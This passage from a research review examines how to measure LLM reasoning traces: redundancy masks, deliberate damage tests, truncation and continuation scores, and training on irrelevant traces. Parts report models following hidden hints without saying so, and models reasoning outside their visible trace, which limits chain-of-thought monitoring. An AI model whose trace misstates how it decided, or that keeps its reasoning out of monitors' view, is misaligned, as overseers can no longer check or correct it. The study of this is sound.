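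This study also shows how to test a threshold. It counts a sentence as redundant if its embedding is similar enough to that of an earlier sentence. Roytburg and colleagues tried 21 similarity cut-offs and compared the resulting model rankings with human rankings based on 100 traces per dataset. Cut-offs between 0.7 and 0.85 agreed best with the human rankings. For backtracking, human and automatic counts ranked 60 traces similarly (0.72) but often differed on the exact number. Comparison with human rankings would also work for testing the masks' windows and n-grams.

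### Damaging traces on purpose

In *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces*, Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty (2026) had five models write step-by-step judgements of 8,600 political claims. They then applied between zero and six kinds of damage to each trace, chosen at random from fourteen. The damage was meant to harm the logic, coherence or use of evidence while leaving the text fluent, so a good score should fall as more kinds are applied.

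Their own score, MarODE, has three parts. The coherence part takes random walks between steps with similar meanings and counts how often a walk moves to a neighbouring step, which should happen often if the steps are in a sensible order. The quality part penalises redundant steps and changes of direction. The evidence part uses a language model to estimate whether the evidence supports or contradicts each step.

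The table gives results in Somers' D, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for no relationship. The damage column shows the range across the five models. The other columns compare the scores with the ratings of three experts, who judged 150 traces from each of four benchmarks.

| Score | Damage | EntailmentBank | ProofWriter | GSM8K | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarODE | 0.24 to 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
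| Coherence part only | 0.17 to 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Quality part only | 0.01 to 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Evidence part only | 0.20 to 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.14 | not given | 0.07 |
| ROSCOE, an older set of metrics | 0.06 to 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.09 |
| Language model as judge | 0.03 to 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Nandi and colleagues report that MarODE improves on ROSCOE by 235 to 279 per cent, but this is a relative gain from a very low base. If there are no ties, a Somers' D of 0.29 means that the score puts two traces with different amounts of damage in the right order about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

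The quality part, which is the closest to a repetition mask, hardly responded to damage, unsurprisingly, since the tests mainly targeted logic and evidence. The quality part agreed moderately with experts on ProofWriter and StrategyQA, but its agreement was close to zero on GSM8K and EntailmentBank. Redundancy seems to matter to human readers on some tasks but not others.

ROSCOE did almost perfectly on many datasets when its developers tested it with their own kinds of damage, but did badly on new kinds of damage. A damage test is therefore convincing only if it includes faults that the score was not built to find. Pasting a loop into a trace would certainly lower a score based on the CogniLoad masks. Reversing the order of the paragraphs would ruin the reasoning but hardly change the score, because it would affect only the few windows and n-grams that cross a paragraph boundary.

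### Where the scores go wrong

In the Brent puzzle, a mask can give a correct trace no credit. Suppose a model writes only "1 yes, 2 no, so purple." The answer and both verdicts are right, but "purple" has no anchor word such as "gloves" nearby, so none of the six tokens is grounded and the signal fraction is zero. By contrast, any text this short gets the maximum compression score of 1, whether it is right or wrong.

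Fluent errors are a bigger problem. Compare these two sentences:

- "Update 2 fails for Brent because he wears purple gloves but last listened to electronic music, so his gloves stay purple."
- "Update 2 applies to Brent because he wears purple gloves and last listened to classical music, so his gloves become yellow."

The first sentence is correct, and the second uses out-of-date information and reaches the wrong answer. Each has 21 tokens, 19 of them grounded. Neither repeats itself or copies twelve consecutive words from the prompt, so both have a signal fraction of 0.90. The model's certainty may not help to separate them either. Feng and colleagues cut traces short and asked the models for an answer. The answers were more consistent the later the traces were cut, and by the end they were highly consistent whether right or wrong.

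Methodical checking has the opposite problem, because a careful solver often has good reason to repeat the same words. In the puzzle Phi-4-reasoning-plus was working on, updates 54, 55 and 57 all require red hair, and Alexander's hair is yellow. A model could reject each one with a line such as "54: for Alexander, hair is yellow, not red, so no". The nine words after the number are identical each time, so the 8-gram rule marks them as repetition and counts only the number as signal, giving a signal fraction of 10 per cent.

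If the model leaves out "for Alexander", only seven words repeat, so the 8-gram rule marks nothing. The signal fraction rises to 100 per cent even though the reasoning is unchanged.

These examples show that such mistakes are possible, but not how common they are. A small study could measure that by having people label a few hundred passages from CogniLoad traces as new work, useful checking, useless repetition or error, without seeing the masks. Comparing their labels with the masks would show which mistakes are common enough to change the ranking of models.

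## What the measures show about reasoning and pattern matching

Even if annotators agreed with every label the masks produce, the labels would not settle whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or matched the puzzle to patterns in its training data. People who argue about this often mean different things by "reasoning", and each meaning requires different evidence.

### Valid steps, causal steps and altered problems

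Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* defines reasoning in its ordinary sense, as reaching a sound conclusion through steps that follow from one another. Testing for reasoning in this sense requires checking the steps.

Researchers who study faithfulness count a model as reasoning through its trace only if the steps cause the answer, so that different steps could have led to a different answer.

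Psychologists often study reasoning with altered problems, because someone who understands a problem should still solve it when irrelevant details change. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) contrasts this with pattern matching, in which everything in a problem cues the response, including details that should not matter. In one of the paper's problems, Chicago is north of Ali, and Ali turns around. Chicago is still north of Ali. The answer would be the same for a painting, but both people and language models do worse with nearby objects such as paintings.

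A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a model that had memorised a worked solution could write valid steps but fail when the numbers in the problem changed.

### What a word-level label can add

The masks cannot test validity, because a wrong inference can use the right words. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on iGSM, a generator of arithmetic word problems that records which quantities each step must use. In one problem, a manatee's organs are its salivary glands plus its ilea (parts of the intestine). A trace that added the number of manatees in a salt marsh instead of the salivary glands would still get the right total, because both numbers happen to be 21. A word-matching rule would count this wrong derivation as grounded, because it uses only quantities from the problem.

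Puduppully and colleagues trained small models, about the size of GPT-2, only on valid traces for problems with up to 15 operations. On new problems, 0.5 per cent of correct answers came with invalid traces at 15 operations, and 31.6 per cent did at 23 operations. About half of these invalid traces had no errors in form or arithmetic, and 377 of those 384 failed because a step used the wrong inputs.

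Sound reasoning can also score badly. The masks counted none of "1 yes, 2 no, so purple" and discarded most of a careful check that repeated its wording. A more extreme case is the log of an A* search, a standard method for finding the shortest path through a maze. Each line is the word "create" or "close", two coordinates and two costs. The log can record a complete and correct search, yet it would compress very well and contain almost no ordinary words.

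Labels cannot show what caused an answer either, because that would require knowing what the model would have answered with a different trace. For altered problems, a researcher mainly needs the answers, though labels could help a little. If a trace for an altered puzzle mentions a value that occurs only in the familiar version, the model was probably recalling that version.

### Cutting the trace short

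Most causal tests build on work from 2023. Lanham and colleagues cut traces short or inserted mistakes and measured the effect on the answers. Turpin and colleagues put biasing hints in prompts and found that models often followed a hint without mentioning it.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turned truncation into a score called Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives its final answer when it has only the first $k$ of the trace's $T$ tokens. Then

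$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k\,\|\,p_T)$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the trace and 0.9 from then on, CIR is 0.27 in bits. If it is 0.9 throughout, CIR is 0.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answer. CIR fell on 19 of them, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. They conclude that where CIR is close to 0, the answer is effectively fixed before the trace starts. But CIR is an average over positions, so it is also low when the first few tokens determine the answer. Moving the jump in the example from halfway to 5 per cent of the way through lowers CIR to 0.03.

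Another of their experiments makes "decided before" more likely. They trained the same model to answer directly, with no trace. The reasoning model ended about 5 percentage points behind the direct one on puzzles where the traces had scored badly, and 18 points ahead where they had scored well.

These results partly support surface measures. When Yu and colleagues rated traces for concrete steps, calculations and rich vocabulary, the more causally important traces scored higher on all three. But on a matrix puzzle, accuracy rose while the traces shrank to vague plans or partial restatements of the instructions. A copying mask could detect the restatements if the model kept the original wording.

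Training can also make a trace matter more. On eight puzzles where CIR had been close to 0, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on 64 traces from a stronger model. CIR ended at about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without this step. Adding CIR to the reward also raised it without lowering accuracy.

### How much of a trace is redundant?

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, cut correct traces after each step and made the model answer. A trace's redundancy is $1-k^*/N$, where $N$ is its number of steps and $k^*$ is the first step after which the answer is right. They also gave the shortened traces to an outside judge, GPT-4o-mini. The table shows average redundancy on GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

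| Model | GSM8K, same model answers | GSM8K, outside judge | MATH-500, same model answers | MATH-500, outside judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8% | 58.1% | 69.0% | 58.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.5% | 59.7% | 91.0% | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 67.5% | 34.1% | 61.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 90.6% | 33.5% | 90.9% | 31.0% |

In six of the eight combinations, the median trace needed only its first step. Zhai and colleagues attribute the later, unneeded steps to rewards that ignore length. They prove that under their model of such rewards, it is never optimal to stop after a finite expected number of steps.

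The percentages probably overstate how much of the reasoning is unnecessary. The measure stops at the first correct answer, even if the model would have switched to a different answer one step later. It also doesn't test an empty trace, so if a model can solve a problem without the trace, nearly all of it counts as redundant. After the trace ends, the model may still work through the problem in its visible answer. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is especially good at reading its own style, which would explain its large lead over the outside judge, but it may instead have solved the problem again.

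In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) asked multiple-choice questions, cut each trace at every tenth of its length, and read the answer from a single token, which left the model no room to reason further. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, five open models scored 31 to 42 per cent with no trace and 49 to 73 per cent with the full trace. The steepest gains came in the last 40 per cent of the trace, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one step is usually enough. Question difficulty probably explains part of the difference from Zhai and colleagues' results. In their data, the small DeepSeek model's redundancy falls from 73 per cent on the easiest MATH-500 problems to 46 per cent on the hardest.

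More text did not always help. On GPQA Diamond, the models answered 7 to 11 per cent of the questions correctly without a trace but incorrectly with the full trace. They also became more confident in both their right and wrong answers.

Ballon and colleagues then replaced the traces with other text of the same length. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with no trace, across the five models and two benchmarks.

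| Text supplied | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| The model's own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| A trace for a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| The model's own trace, with its tokens shuffled | +0.3 to +10.8 |

These models clearly use the content and order of what they write, not just its length or style.

Under the CogniLoad masks, two of these controls would probably raise the signal fraction when they should lower it. Replacing a trace with one from another puzzle would leave coverage the same, because the new trace's hats and colours would still be on the word list, but less of the text would match the prompt and be masked as copied. Shuffling a trace would destroy nearly every repeated 8-gram and copied 12-gram, while many colours would still land near an anchor word by chance.

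### Letting the model continue from each step

Truncation forces an early answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, instead let the model continue from each step 50 times and recorded how often it reached the same final answer. A step's "advantage" is the change in that share when the step is added:

$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

$V(s)$ is the share of continuations from the text so far, $s$, that reach the answer, and $Q(s,a)$ is that share after adding step $a$.

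In one geometry solution, two steps look like the same routine self-check. The first mentions a possible error in the setup and has no effect. The second mentions a possible error in the coordinates of point A, which reveals a wrong sign and increases the probability of the final answer from 52 to 94 per cent. An anchored match might distinguish them because only the second names something in the problem, but it would score every other mention of point A the same way.

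Du and colleagues call a step consequential if it changes the probability by more than 10 percentage points, with high statistical confidence. In traces from Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode off, only 1.8 per cent of steps met this standard. They then trained language models to find these steps from the text alone. In traces with wrong answers, the best detectors scored about 0.3, while sampling noise limits even a perfect detector to about 0.6. In traces with right answers, they scored at most 0.10, against a limit of between 0.51 and 0.64. A word-matching rule is unlikely to do better than these trained models.

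A step with no advantage may still be necessary. If the model would almost always have written an equivalent step anyway, adding it doesn't change the chance of a correct answer. This also affects one of Du and colleagues' interpretations. With thinking mode on, 61 per cent of responses were likely to end correctly from the first step, up from 24 per cent with it off. Du and colleagues describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins. But every continuation contains fresh reasoning, so the result may only mean that the model reliably reasons its way to the answer.

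Their version of the 2023 hint test is easier to interpret. They asked Qwen3-1.7B whether the narrators of 100 personal anecdotes had behaved badly. Without a hint, 58 per cent of the traces had at least one consequential step. With a hint, only 15 per cent did, and the model gave the hinted answer 95 per cent of the time. Most of the traces it wrote after a hint had no measurable effect on the verdict.

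### Corrupting steps

Researchers can also damage part of a trace and see whether the answer changes. Wang and colleagues did the reverse in their replays, where they corrected a coding agent's false claim. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) identifies a serious flaw in many tests that damage the trace. Worked solutions in GSM8K usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24," so a test that corrupts the last third of the solution also corrupts the stated answer. If the test adds one to each number, for example, the stated answer becomes 25.

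For Qwen2.5-3B, corrupting the last third of the reasoning trace lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed only the answer line, the same corruption lowered accuracy by just 4 points. The original test had therefore mostly measured whether the model copied the answer line.

Garcia then combined correct reasoning with a wrong answer line. Models with about 7 billion parameters got almost nothing right. Larger models were affected much less. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 followed the wrong line 30 per cent of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B did so about 1 per cent of the time. In a set of problems without answer lines, the opening third of the solutions mattered most because it defined the values they needed.

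These models copied the last line when reading solutions that someone else had written. When they wrote their own, fewer than 5 per cent of the answers were determined early, so the copying reflects how they read a finished solution rather than how they write one. Garcia recommends that every corruption study also test the question alone, record where the answer is stated, and damage each part of the solution in turn.

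Formatting can distort truncation tests too. In Ballon and colleagues' experiment, 27 per cent of Qwen3-8B's traces contained a command for drawing a box around the answer. The command pushed the model towards option A, and the model's accuracy fell when it received the last tenth of its own trace.

### Passing a trace to another model

If a trace contains a real derivation, another reader should be able to use it. Yu and colleagues' second score, Sufficiency of Reasoning, tests this by removing the stated answer from the trace and checking whether GPT-4o-mini reaches the same answer with and without the question. Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 puzzles during training. The test is lenient because a trace can pass without containing every step. A model could also pass by restating the question, so when Yu and colleagues used the score as a reward, they added a stricter version that removes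 paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained.

Ballon and colleagues took questions on which a weaker model's partial trace led to a wrong answer, and gave that trace to a stronger model. With the first 20 per cent of the trace, the stronger model was right 21 to 34 per cent of the time if it had to answer at once and 43 to 68 per cent if it could keep reasoning. With 80 per cent of the trace, these ranges fell to 16 to 25 and 26 to 50 per cent. The stronger model recovered less often when it was given more of the faulty trace, so the trace's content was influencing its answers. A trace can therefore carry usable information to another model and still be wrong, which is a reason not to treat transfer as a test of validity.

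### Changing the surface of the problem

Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of iGSM problems but asked about a different quantity. On problems with 20 operations, the models seem to have handled the new questions well, with accuracy of 86.9 per cent compared with 84.5 per cent on the originals. However, the share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4 to 3.7 per cent, and from 1.3 to 9.6 per cent in a version with more irrelevant statements.

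Between 89 and 97 per cent of the unnecessary quantities were steps towards the answer to the *original* question. Every training question had asked for the last quantity in the chain, and the models had partly learned to work towards it. Earlier researchers had taken the lack of wasted steps on the standard questions as evidence of planning, which this habit could equally explain. The masks would not detect the habit either, because the extra steps are new text about real quantities.

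In work first posted in June 2026, Studdiford and Lupyan gave everyday problems to 142 people and 46 language models to see whether people do any better. People were right 71 per cent of the time, DeepSeek-R1 90 per cent and GPT-5.2 87 per cent. Small changes in content had large effects. Told that coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, 79 per cent of people said that the coffee gets colder. When the problem mentioned stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1 per cent said that the stew gets colder.

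The human pattern of errors most resembled that of Gemma-4-12B, which was right only 61 per cent of the time. Studdiford and Lupyan switched off some of the model's attention heads to see which made it resemble people. Switching off heads that responded to content, such as "painting" or "mountain", reduced the resemblance much more than switching off those that responded to abstract relations, such as "north of". They conclude that people and language models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning, and that content-sensitive errors alone cannot show that a model does not reason.

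The last point is persuasive, but the evidence about how people think is indirect. Two systems can make similar mistakes for different reasons, and no one tested the cause in people by switching off parts of their brains. Some of the "errors" may be sensible readings of an odd story. A reader who sees stew and a stove may assume that the stove matters, since there would otherwise be little reason to mention it. In a repeat with 70 people, participants tended to make the same mistakes twice, which rules out random guessing but not this explanation. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that people can also reason abstractly and that the best models avoid many human mistakes.

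### Training on meaningless traces

The strongest evidence against taking traces at face value comes from models trained on traces that don't match their problems. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. They trained some on solutions alone, some on solutions preceded by a correct A* log, and some on solutions preceded by a log from a different maze. Puduppully and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, later ran a similar experiment with iGSM and added traces with scrambled opening sentences. The table shows how often the models were right.

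| Traces in training | Mazes | iGSM, up to 15 operations | iGSM, exactly 15 | iGSM, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |
| Correct | 79.9% | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| From other problems | 83.3% | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | – | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | – | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% |

In the mazes, irrelevant traces helped as much as correct ones. In more open, cave-like mazes, they helped far more, with 89.1 per cent right compared with 56.2 per cent for correct traces. None of the traces these models wrote was a valid search of the maze they were solving.

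The follow-up limits how far this result extends. On iGSM, irrelevant traces were worse than no traces, and on the harder problems accuracy was close to the 15 per cent a model would get by always answering zero. Accuracy there was far higher with correct traces.

Extra tokens may give a model extra computation whatever they contain. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 New York University study in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable trace. The maze models may have used irrelevant logs in the same way, whereas long arithmetic needs intermediate results that later steps can use. This explanation is speculative, but it would reconcile the two experiments.

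The scrambled traces are weaker evidence than they appear. The checker rejects a whole trace if any part is unreadable, so none of them passed. But in the 10 per cent version, much of the working remained, because most sentences were intact and the scrambled block kept the numbers from the sentences it replaced.

Ballon and colleagues offer their controls as a way to reconcile claims about "reasonless" tokens with evidence that content matters. Accuracy fell when they gave swapped traces to existing reasoning models, which had learned to use their own traces. Valmeekam and colleagues instead trained models on swapped traces from the start. Together, the experiments suggest that a model can learn to benefit from irrelevant text, but that the reasoning models Ballon and colleagues tested depend on the content of their traces.

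Reinforcement learning did not reliably make the maze traces more valid. On the cave-like mazes, it raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, but the share of its correct solutions with valid traces fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. The reward depended only on the solution, so this training did not favour valid traces.

### The dispute over what traces mean

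In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that readers should not expect a trace to mean what it appears to mean. They object to using traces as explanations or as grounds for trust, though they do not deny that traces help models. In one experiment they describe, people who saw a trace or a summary of it were more likely to accept the model's answer, whether or not it was right. They recommend checking the solution itself.

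Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. On this view, the trace works like mumbling to jog one's memory. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagreed, saying that the company's model reasons "like a human would" and that some well-known negative results came from a quirk of obsolete models. The essay's main example is the unit distance problem, an open problem in geometry that OpenAI's model solved in May 2026. Nobody had written a solution for the model to retrieve, although it may have assembled one from familiar pieces. Solving a new problem is evidence of the model's ability, but it doesn't show whether the trace describes how the model found the solution.

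The case for traces as evidence is strongest when it rests on causal tests. Ballon and colleagues' controls show that a trace's content matters, and Yu and colleagues show that training can make it matter more. Puduppully and colleagues accept that monitoring imperfect traces can be useful, and that an invalid trace does not rule out useful reasoning inside the model. They warn about unfamiliar problems, where the link between a correct answer and a valid trace was weakest. A developer who checks traces only on routine tasks could easily miss this weakness.

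Outsiders cannot run these tests on the original traces of many of the most capable models. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publicly reveal raw traces. For the unit distance problem, OpenAI released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. *Beyond Training* (2026) also reports that OpenAI provides only summaries, but it lists an Anthropic setting that returns the raw trace to developers who request it. A mask applied to a summary would measure the summary's wording, and most of the original trace's repetition would probably be gone.

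Even a raw trace may contain a shrinking share of a model's reasoning. The OpenAI paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that models' ability to reason without writing the reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. A newer model with a short, unrepetitive trace may therefore be reasoning more efficiently, or it may be doing more of its reasoning outside the trace, where it can't be labeled.
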